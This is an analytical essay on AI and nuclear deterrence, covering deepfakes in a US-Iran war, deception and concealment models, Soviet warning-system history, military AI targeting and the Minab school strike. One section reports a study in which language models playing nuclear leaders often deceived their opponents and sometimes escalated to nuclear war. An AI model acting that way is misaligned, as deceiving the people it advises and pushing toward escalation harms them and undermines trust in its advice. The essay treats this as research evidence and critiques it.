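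The false images had some basis in fact. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* notes that genuine satellite images showed damage to the Bahrain base, and that Iranian missiles reportedly hit the base in Qatar. An analyst who rejected every claim of damage because one picture was fake would have been wrong.

Another viral image showed aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground in Iran, supposedly as decoys. AI had also generated this image, according to Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026). A pilot who believed the image might mistake a real aircraft for a painted decoy.

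The political scientist James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, warned that deepfakes and other false information, including material from terrorists or other third parties, could lead states to exaggerate a threat. But Edward Geist, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, said in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023) that it was still difficult for an outsider to convince the United States and Russia that each was attacking the other, because of how they confirm an attack. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit Geist's view so far, since fakes easily reached the public and some newsrooms but had no visible effect on military decisions. However, a government that had nearly acted on a fake would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

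### When people dismiss true evidence as fake

On February 28, 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that investigators confirmed the photograph was authentic.

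They also describe Iranians who distrusted real Israeli warnings of strikes in June 2025. The warnings were often vague or inaccurate, AI-generated alerts circulated alongside official ones, and a communications blackout made the warnings hard to check. People could therefore misjudge a real danger even if they didn't believe any particular fake.

Common fakes can make even genuine photographs weaker evidence. Suppose an intelligence analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is moving its launchers, and then sees a photograph of them on the road. If such a photograph would appear 90 percent of the time when the launchers were moving and 1 percent of the time when they weren't, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 91 percent. If fakes become so common that a photograph would appear 30 percent of the time when the launchers weren't moving, the estimate should rise only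 to 25 percent, even if this photograph happens to be genuine.

Governments will also find it harder to convince others that their evidence is real. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A government accused with similar photographs today could say they were AI-generated, and countries without their own satellites might not know whom to believe.

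A leader who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm may wait too long and lose the chance to retaliate. Geist gives this as an example of how a country could win a nuclear war. A submarine force that could survive the attack would reduce this danger, because the leader could wait for proof and still respond.

### Geist's argument that AI helps the side that hides

Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it doesn't make retaliatory forces vulnerable. He expects AI to be very useful for deception, and doubts that more sensors and faster computers will ever give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield.

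Part of his argument is that data can be unreliable. As Lin (2025) explains in a review of the book, a searcher who receives false reports needs some theory about which ones to ignore. Collecting more reports won't provide that theory if the deceiver may have planted them too.

Geist also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. If a satellite sees ten similar trucks on one pass and ten on the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them up, though fast methods can find the most likely match. A third pass raises the number to about 13 trillion. With three or more passes, no known method can guarantee finding the best match quickly in every case as the number of trucks grows.

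This limit applies to the hardest cases, and Lin points out that most real cases may be easier. Approximate answers may also be good enough for a commander in an ordinary battle. They are less useful for a disarming strike, because the few launchers they miss could still retaliate. But AI may find shortcuts that nearly always work, so complexity alone is weak protection for a nuclear force.

Geist's argument is stronger on what the hiding side can do. That side has complete data on how its own launchers behave, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest using it to build a "fog of war machine," software that plans deception. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarizes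 how such software might work. It would coordinate decoys, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hiding side could also add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that an opponent's detection software learns to mistake real traffic for fake. They acknowledge that commanders have often avoided deception because it uses resources that could go into fighting, and because an opponent who sees through it may learn more than if nobody had tried it.

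### Do more sensors make deception harder?

Other analysts, including Gottemoeller and Bracken, expect sensors to overcome concealment and deception. Lin cites Bracken's view that combining many kinds of sensors reveals more than each could alone. A painting of an aircraft may look real on camera, but it has no metal body to reflect radar and no engine to give off heat.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300 decoys. On any one sensor, each launcher has a 95 percent chance of looking real and each decoy has an 80 percent chance. A searcher using one sensor would accept about 95 launchers and 240 decoys. If the searcher uses four independent sensors and accepts only vehicles that look real on all of them, about 81 launchers and 123 decoys remain. Real launchers rise from 28 to 40 percent of the accepted vehicles, but the searcher misses about 19 launchers instead of 5. A less strict rule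 would miss fewer launchers but accept more decoys.

The sensors may not be independent either, because a metal decoy with a heater and a radio could fool all four at once. Such a decoy costs more to build than a painted silhouette, so additional sensors make deception more expensive even when they can't prevent it.

The field evidence is mixed. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, argues that militaries repeatedly tricked their opponents in 2025 despite satellites, drones and AI, and cites Ukraine's Spiderweb raid. But Israel found Iranian leaders who were trying to hide. Neither case tested a prepared nuclear force against a search that had to find nearly every weapon. That requirement makes Geist's side of the argument stronger for nuclear forces than for an ordinary war.

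### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, turn the race between concealment and detection into a formal model. It concerns countries that might try to build nuclear weapons in secret, rather than nuclear-armed states hiding their launchers. They present it as a way to structure the problem and not as a forecast. Its central measure is the Relative Advantage Index:

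RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to conceal a secret program, D is the international ability to detect one, and t is time in years. A positive index means concealment exceeds detection. Allison and Herzog assume, rather than measure, starting scores of 20 for P and 50 for D, so the initial index is −30.

Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

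The growth rate g is 0.23 if AI progress is limited, 0.33 if it is disruptive and 1.19 if it is transformative. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. In the basic version, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" version, governments invest heavily, and detection gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

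The probability of detecting a secret program depends on the index:

Probability = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

The constant κ is 0.4 in the basic version and 0.6 in the moonshot. At 0.4, the probability is about 98 percent when detection leads by 10 points and about 12 percent when concealment leads by 10. The result therefore depends mostly on how many years concealment is ahead. Concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years under limited AI progress and about 1.1 years under transformative progress.

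In the model, countries attempt secret programs at a rate of 0.05 a year. In another version, the rate can rise as much as fourfold as concealment gains a large lead, because more countries see an opportunity. The table shows the probability of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| AI progress | Basic detection | Moonshot detection | Basic, with more attempts | Moonshot, with more attempts |
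|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Near 0 | 16% | Near 0 |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works well if it arrives before concealment pulls ahead. Allison and Herzog find that, when concealment is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. Under transformative progress, even the moonshot comes too late to make much difference unless the number of attempts also rises.

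AI has already passed the level at which it stalls in the limited scenario, roughly that of a capable graduate student. The percentages for the transformative scenario still aren't a prediction, because a secret program needs nuclear material, buildings and people. In the model, concealment also improves smoothly while detection improves in jumps. In a search for launchers, both might improve in jumps, for example when one side launches a new satellite network or the other introduces a better decoy.

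### How hiding can reassure one side and frighten the other

A government that can hide its launchers has less reason to fear a disarming strike, and so less reason to launch early or delegate authority. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second-strike capability. Successful deception could therefore make both sides safer.

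Decoys can also make the opponent more afraid. If 100 launchers leave their garrisons with 300 convincing dummies, the opponent may see 400 launchers preparing for war. Fake radio traffic could make the movement look even larger. The government that sent them out may only want to protect its force, but its opponent has to consider that all 400 may be real and about to fire.

Geist and Blumenthal expect deception to produce a "more jittery world," in which governments know they can't see what their rivals are hiding. Even an honest attempt to build trust might fail, because each side could suspect the other of staging what it showed.

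Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union concealed how few intercontinental missiles it had and Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production. US intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US analysts lowered their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States, the stronger power, was already expanding its own missile force, and Soviet secrecy had helped persuade it to do so faster.

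A government can protect its ability to retaliate by hiding where its launchers are, even if its rivals know how many it has. Hiding the number as well gives an attacker more to worry about, but also gives a frightened rival reason to plan for the largest force it can imagine.

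## Using AI to judge whether an attack is coming

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the search RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack," and enlisted its East European allies. The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. Like many AI tools today, the model was meant to give a quick and objective answer from more information than analysts could weigh themselves, though it was not AI in the modern sense.

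Much of the public evidence about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret US review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials, so its evidence about Soviet thinking is mostly second-hand.

### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB began using the model in 1979. Its premise was that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger than the Soviet Union. The database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

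The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results every month. A partly blacked-out passage in the review mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no sign that military plans were tied to the model, and couldn't tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted it partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

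The model's main weakness was its premise that the United States became more likely to attack as Soviet relative strength fell. A bad harvest could reduce Soviet strength without changing American intentions. The United States had been far stronger in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and had not attacked. A more powerful computer would have produced the same kind of answer faster, without correcting the premise.

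### Why collectors sent alarming reports

The Soviet Union had reason to want early signs of an attack. It calculated that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would leave Moscow about eight minutes of warning. The missiles could not reach Moscow from their planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources overestimated their range by 700 km. The KGB believed that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so detecting that decision would provide far more warning than a better radar could.

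KGB officers abroad therefore looked for preparations. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) lists some of the signs, including unusually full parking lots at government buildings, the dispersal of blood banks, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums moving their collections to safety. Moscow also wanted to know about movements of gold, jewelry and rare paintings.

In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London station's political officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was near. The station sent alarmist reports anyway, because Moscow kept demanding information. These reports could then confirm the fears that had led Moscow to ask for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, served in the London station and was an important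 source for Western accounts of RYAN.

Even accurate reports could have misled Moscow. The final list of signs, completed in 1986, had 292 entries. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious for innocent reasons in any two-week period, about 15 would look suspicious in each period. An officer who reported those 15 and left out the other 277 would give a false impression even though every report was true. An AI system that used only the officer's reports would be misled in the same way.

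### How close did Able Archer 83 come to war?

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the release of nuclear weapons. That year they used new procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, says that the wider series of exercises included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 US soldiers, and that some participants mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes."

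The Advisory Board reports that the Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions in response. Some Soviet units moved nuclear weapons to their aircraft by helicopter, stopped routine flights and kept aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. US intelligence had not detected large-scale preparations for war. A CIA (1997) study of RYAN also concluded that Soviet fears in this period were closer to genuine than to propaganda.

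Miles, who used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. East German officers knew its script in advance. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real release order. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. Miles also shows that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said the fundamental decisions about RYAN had yet to be made.

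The two accounts of RYAN seem to conflict, since the Advisory Board says the model produced monthly scores from 1979. They may be describing different parts of RYAN. The KGB could have been calculating Soviet strength for years while its experts were still arguing about how to combine the warning signs.

The evidence that some Soviet air units took unusual precautions is fairly strong, and so is Miles's evidence that the Politburo was not about to order an attack. Neither shows what every Soviet commander believed. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Schaefer and colleagues note that most of the newly available East German and KGB files on RYAN don't discuss Able Archer.

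In 1984, American analysts told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board thought the evidence did not justify so much certainty. It recommended setting out each plausible explanation, then estimating its probability and the harm if the government wrongly rejected it.

Suppose analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 20 percent chance that it is real. Ignoring real alarm would do 100 points of harm, and taking precautions against propaganda would do 5. The expected harm is 20 points for ignoring the alarm and 4 for taking precautions, so the government should take precautions even though the alarm is probably propaganda. During Able Archer, the American general Leonard Perroots avoided the larger risk by not raising his forces' alert level when Soviet forces raised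 theirs. The board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct.

### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center when satellite data indicated that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged the warning to be an error. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

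The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits Petrov with averting a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. In later interviews, Petrov said he did call them, but told them the alarm was false. The satellites had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

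The KGB officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because their superiors expected them. Petrov, by contrast, rejected an alarming report from a machine because it didn't fit what he knew about nuclear strategy. He also had only minutes to decide, while officers working on RYAN looked for preparations over weeks or months. A government needs to judge both slow preparations and sudden alarms, because what it already believes about a rival's intentions affects how much an alarm should worry it.

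### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that before any alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Out of 10 million occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

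If a second system with the same accuracy also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance of an attack rises to about 99 percent. But if both systems always make the same errors, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at about 9 percent. If even one in ten of each system's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both, the chance is about 49 percent.

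| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 91% |

The second row shows why an assessment of a rival's intentions can matter as much as the sensors. If analysts, or software like the KGB's, had already led a government to put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, the same single alarm would make an attack look 91 percent likely. A mistaken assessment in the weeks before a crisis could therefore make a routine false alarm look like an almost certain attack.

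Petrov's reasoning instead lowers the estimated chance that an alarm is real. Suppose that only 1 percent of real attacks would show up as a handful of missiles, while false alarms nearly always look like that. With the same starting chance of 1 in 10,000, an alarm showing five missiles means only about a 0.1 percent chance of attack. But an enemy that knew the officers reasoned this way could start with a small strike on command posts.

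AI can make shared errors harder to notice. Two programs may rely on the same model or learn from the same faulty data. A language model may read a satellite alert, an officer's message about that alert and a news report based on the message, and describe them as three separate sources. An opponent can also create a shared error by planting false evidence.

### How armed forces use AI for assessment in 2026

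Governments publish little about AI in nuclear warning. Apart from NORAD's Pathfinder system, most public evidence about AI in military assessment comes from conventional war. The best-documented American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, named after the Pentagon's Project Maven.

Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for the system.

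Maven's clearest benefit is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that US commanders in the Iran war received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Earlier, an Army unit using Maven with 20 people working on targeting performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war.

Maven's accuracy is less clear. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current software can do.

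Kahn and colleagues note that most military decision-support systems are still in development. These systems can help find patterns, predict events and propose courses of action, all of which would also help an officer judge whether a rival is preparing to attack. But a commander can often recheck a target before striking it, while a missile warning may leave only minutes to respond.

### The Minab school strike

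The most closely examined error of the Iran war was the strike on the school in Minab. At least one US missile hit the school, according to an Associated Press (2026) reconstruction. A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The military had believed the site was part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

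In July 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its findings, and members of Congress demanded that it do so, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. More detailed explanations therefore depend on unnamed sources:

- A CNN report carried by KEYT quotes an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.
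- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency." The military's own target-development software displayed such alerts.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes flawed intelligence databases and a missed note that the site was a school.

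Critics blamed civilian deaths in the war on over-reliance on AI, but Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, and a simple internet search might have found the school. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

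If CNN's sources are right, the officials disregarded a machine's warning that its data might be wrong, so Minab was not a simple case of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's confident answer. AI could still have contributed indirectly by letting the military strike so many targets so quickly that staff had little time to check each one, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

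Old data would cause errors in nuclear assessment too. Suppose a rival's missile unit moved to a new base a year ago, but an American database still places it at the old one. Software that compares the database with new satellite images might take the empty garages as a sign that the launchers had left for war. The software could recognize the garages perfectly and still give a false warning. If ten entries in a list of 1,000 sites are out of date, better image recognition won't correct them unless somebody also checks how old each entry is.

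### Experiments on trusting machines too much

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 people in nine countries, using national security scenarios. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people trusted the advice.

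In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues used the same design with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This let the researchers measure both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

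This result is encouraging, but it may not hold in a warning center. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit for a survey that typically took 12 minutes. They had not yet served as officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The comparison also can't show whether training caused the difference, since people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways.

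Better software could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose AI tool has correctly reported "no attack" every day for ten years has had little practice at disagreeing with it. The officer might accept a false alarm, or overlook signs of a real attack because the tool hasn't raised an alarm.

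Wrongly rejecting a computer's assessment can also be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Petrov, by contrast, was right to doubt his computer, so a general rule to trust or distrust machines would not have worked in both cases.

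### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Analysts may also ask a language model what a rival's leaders are likely to do. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved as leaders of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

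On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose what it would do. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told that the move was unintended.

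The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

Deadlines had a large effect on which model won. Claude won all of its games against other models without a time limit but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. This should worry anyone who plans to consult a language model during a missile warning, because the same model may give very different advice when the question includes a deadline.

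The experiment is weaker evidence of how a model would perform as an adviser, because the models were playing to win a game, with no human leader to persuade and no real deaths to consider. There were also few games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with deadlines, but if two players are equally good, one of them will win all three games a quarter of the time by chance. All three models are now out of date, and newer ones might behave better or worse.

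Payne's results would be most relevant to a government that used a language model to predict its rival's actions. A model that tends to escalate might predict that others will escalate too, and so overestimate the chance of attack. The calculation above shows how much an error in that estimate could matter when an alarm comes.

### Could AI buy time and catch false alarms?

There is a good case that AI could make nuclear warning safer. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that automated data processing could help operators recognize threats and false signals when there is too much data for people to handle. In Petrov's case, software might have compared the satellite report with the angle of the sun, the cloud cover and the radar data within seconds. It might also recognize when an apparent attack matches a training exercise, as the one in NORAD's 1979 false alarm did.

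Suppose such a tool correctly dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms in the earlier example and wrongly dismisses 1 percent of the real alarms. The chance that a remaining alarm is real would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. But the share of real attacks that the system misses would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not accept that. The tool would also help much less if it relied on the same faulty data as the sensors.

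AI could help with slower judgments too. It could track all 292 of the KGB's signs, including the reassuring ones that collectors had little reason to report. It could also list the competing explanations that the Advisory Board wanted and identify what evidence would distinguish them. If launchers had left their garrison, for example, it could check whether the same unit had held an exercise in the same month of previous years. If AI did this days before a crisis peaked, leaders would have time to contact their rivals.

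Saving time is only useful if people use it to check the information. If software cuts the time needed to confirm a missile warning from four minutes to one, a president could have three more minutes to think, but commanders might expect a decision three minutes sooner. In the Iran war, the US military used much of the speed it gained from AI to attack more targets, and if CNN's sources are right, officials said they were still too rushed to recheck old intelligence.

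## When doubt leads to escalation and when it leads to restraint

Intelligence can only give leaders an estimate of how likely an enemy is to attack. Leaders still have to decide how high that likelihood must be before they act, and their decision depends partly on how much damage they think a first strike would prevent.

Suppose a government has to choose between striking first and waiting. A war it starts would cost it L1, a war the enemy starts would cost it L2, and peace costs nothing. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting costs it p × L2 on average. Striking first looks better only if

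p > L1/L2

The loss a state expects if it strikes first (L1) is normally smaller than the loss it expects if it is struck first (L2), because a first strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. AI that tracks those weapons could reduce L1 further.

| Situation | L1 | L2 | Striking first looks better if the believed chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tracking | 95 | 100 | 95% |
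| AI tracking, fully trusted | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| AI tracking, trusted only 70 percent | 70.5 | 100 | 70.5% |

In the last row, doubt about its own AI makes the government more willing to wait. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance of losing 60 and a 30 percent chance that the tracking fails and it loses 95, for an expected loss of 70.5.

People who agree about the tracking may still disagree about L1. Sam Winter-Levy described two schools of thought to 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so devastating that destroying the rest would hardly matter. For them, L1 stays close to L2 until an attacker can find almost everything. The other school, which has long shaped US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If a government thinks this way, its threshold would fall with each improvement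 in tracking.

The rule assumes that peace involves no loss, but a government that waits may have to give up territory or abandon an ally. If peace on the enemy's terms means a loss of 10 points, the threshold becomes (L1 − 10)/(L2 − 10), which lowers the 60 percent figure to about 56. The rule also leaves out moral and political objections to starting a nuclear war. Winter-Levy notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected the public to reject a preemptive strike and did not want to be the aggressor. Finally, the rule covers only two options, but a real government can also negotiate, disperse its forces or prepare to launch on warning, and each of these may change the enemy's plans.

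### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Better tracking by one side can also make both sides more afraid of being attacked. If country A can find more of country B's launchers, A has less to lose by striking first. B may then think an attack by A is more likely, and A may worry that B will strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written at the think tank RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could drive each other into war this way. The book version (Schelling, 1980) begins with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

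In Schelling's basic model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both players know these chances. With these values, a player does better by attacking if the other is more than 50 percent likely to attack.

If both chances are 20 percent, neither player has a reason to attack. Each can see this about the other, so worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. If one player's chance rises to 51 percent, the other will attack in self-defense, and the first player, expecting this, will attack too. Between calculating players, then, fear has no effect below the threshold and makes war certain above it, rather than building up gradually.

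Schelling also allows for surprise attacks that might fail. If surprise works only 70 percent of the time for either player, the threshold rises from 50 to 65 percent. Distrust of AI tracking has the same effect in the table.

A threshold like this could make better intelligence look harmless for years, because each improvement in tracking would bring a government closer to the point where it would strike without visibly changing its behavior. The model also requires each side to know how likely the other is to attack by mistake, but real governments conceal this or don't know it.

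Fear can still compound if it makes people more likely to attack by mistake. The homeowner's nervousness may frighten the burglar, whose reaction makes the homeowner more nervous. Schelling found a similar process in warning systems. A warning officer can mistake an attack for a flock of seagulls, or seagulls for an attack, and a rule that reduces one error usually increases the other. A frightened government will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes a mistaken launch more likely, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too.

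Suppose each side in a crisis has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake, plus half of what it believes the other side's chance is. Both chances will settle at 2 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they will settle at 10 percent, and if each adds all of it, they will keep rising. Software that automatically became more sensitive when a rival went on alert would strengthen this feedback, perhaps faster than officials could notice.

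### Frightened defenders and overconfident attackers

AI could push a government toward a first strike by raising p, its estimate of the chance that it will be attacked, or by lowering L1, the losses it expects if it starts the war. The government would then be acting out of fear if p had risen, or overconfidence if L1 had fallen.

Fear of attack alone is a weak reason for a vulnerable country to strike first. Suppose a small nuclear power thinks its launchers are exposed but can't destroy much of its stronger enemy's force. A war would do it 100 points of damage whoever started it, so under the rule no level of fear would justify striking first. The pressure to use its weapons before it loses them has to come from something the rule omits, such as a hope that early nuclear use would halt an invasion. If the country counts losing its missiles unfired as another 10 points of damage, the likelihood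 of attack needed to justify striking first falls from 100 to about 91 percent.

A frightened government may also misread its rival. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and Western countries mean different things by deterrence. In Russian military thinking, deterrence is a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and other measures and relies more on coercion. A Russian move meant as pressure could therefore look like preparation for an attack to Western analysts, or to software built on their assumptions, even if the software worked as designed. The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI.

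An overconfident government would strike first with much less fear of being attacked. Suppose it puts the chance of enemy attack at 65 percent. With the numbers in the table, it would strike if it fully trusted its AI tracking but wait if it trusted the tracking only 70 percent. If 70 percent is the right level of trust, overconfidence alone would cause the war. Such a government might never intend to fight a nuclear war, but might start by bombing missile bases with conventional weapons because it believed the enemy couldn't respond.

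### A wargame with 580 players

The best experimental evidence on whether fear or confidence is more dangerous comes from a wargame about hacking, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The game involved 580 players in 115 teams, who played online and at sites in the United States, Norway, Argentina and Thailand, including the US Naval War College, Harvard and Stanford. About 71 percent of the players were American, 56 percent had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts.

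Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, which was equal in strength to its neighbor, Other State. Both had nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, took control of the region and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, Other State invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. After each scenario, the teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan, and each member completed a survey.

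The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a cyberattack that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Some learned that they were vulnerable to the same kind of attack from Other State. Some had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
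|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half that rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and every team that used them in the second had the exploit. Teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert, while almost 90 percent of those with the exploit did. No team wrote in its plan that fear of its own vulnerability was a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players in the vulnerability-only condition, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

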